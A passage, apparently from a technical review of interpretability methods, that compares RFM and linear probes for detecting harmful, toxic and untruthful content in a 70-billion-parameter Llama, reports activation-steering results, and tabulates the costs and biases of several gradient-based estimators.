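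The results for harmful, toxic and untruthful content are similar, as measured by the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the best RFM method scored 0.850 on requests for harmful actions, against 0.825 for the best linear one. On toxic messages, linear regression alone was slightly ahead, at 0.754 against 0.751, and a model trained specifically for that test reached 0.772.

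To see whether these directions also affect what the language model writes, Beaglehole and colleagues added each layer's top eigenvector to the activations. This could make a model restate a Python program in JavaScript, and RFM directions received the highest average ratings of the five methods compared. The researchers ran 15 of the translations that had received full marks; 14 worked and the other needed one bracket removed. This is good evidence that some of the RFM's directions influence the language model's output. But the researchers point out that a direction that separates two classes need not turn one class into the other, and they do not know why the same direction so often does both.

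### Costs and biases compared

The random probe is the natural default for estimating the trace because it takes no more computation than a loss gradient and has no systematic error. The other methods are useful mainly for estimating a different quantity, or when derivatives or data are unavailable.

| Method | Cost | Target quantity | Known bias or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Jacobians | One backward pass per output and example | G | None for the examples used |
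| Random signs on the outputs | One backward pass per example | tr G, or G if it fits in memory | Unbiased; noisy if the outputs' gradients overlap |
| Shared random signs on the inputs | One forward and one backward derivative per probe and example | ‖G‖²_F | Too high with few examples |
| Weak input noise | Two or three forward passes per direction and example | tr G | Error grows with the square of the noise; rounding errors if the noise is very weak |
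| Loss gradients | One backward pass per example | Average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ | Nearly ignores examples the model gets confidently right |
| Loss gradients with sampled tokens | One backward pass per sampled token | Average of JᵀFJ | Gives little weight to confident predictions, right or wrong |
| WᵀW | One matrix multiplication, no data | Amplification by one layer | Relies on the ansatz except at the output matrix; scale is arbitrary |
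| RFM fitted to activations | One forward pass per labelled prompt, plus the kernel fits | AGOP of a separate concept detector | Shows what predicts the label, not what affects the language model's output |
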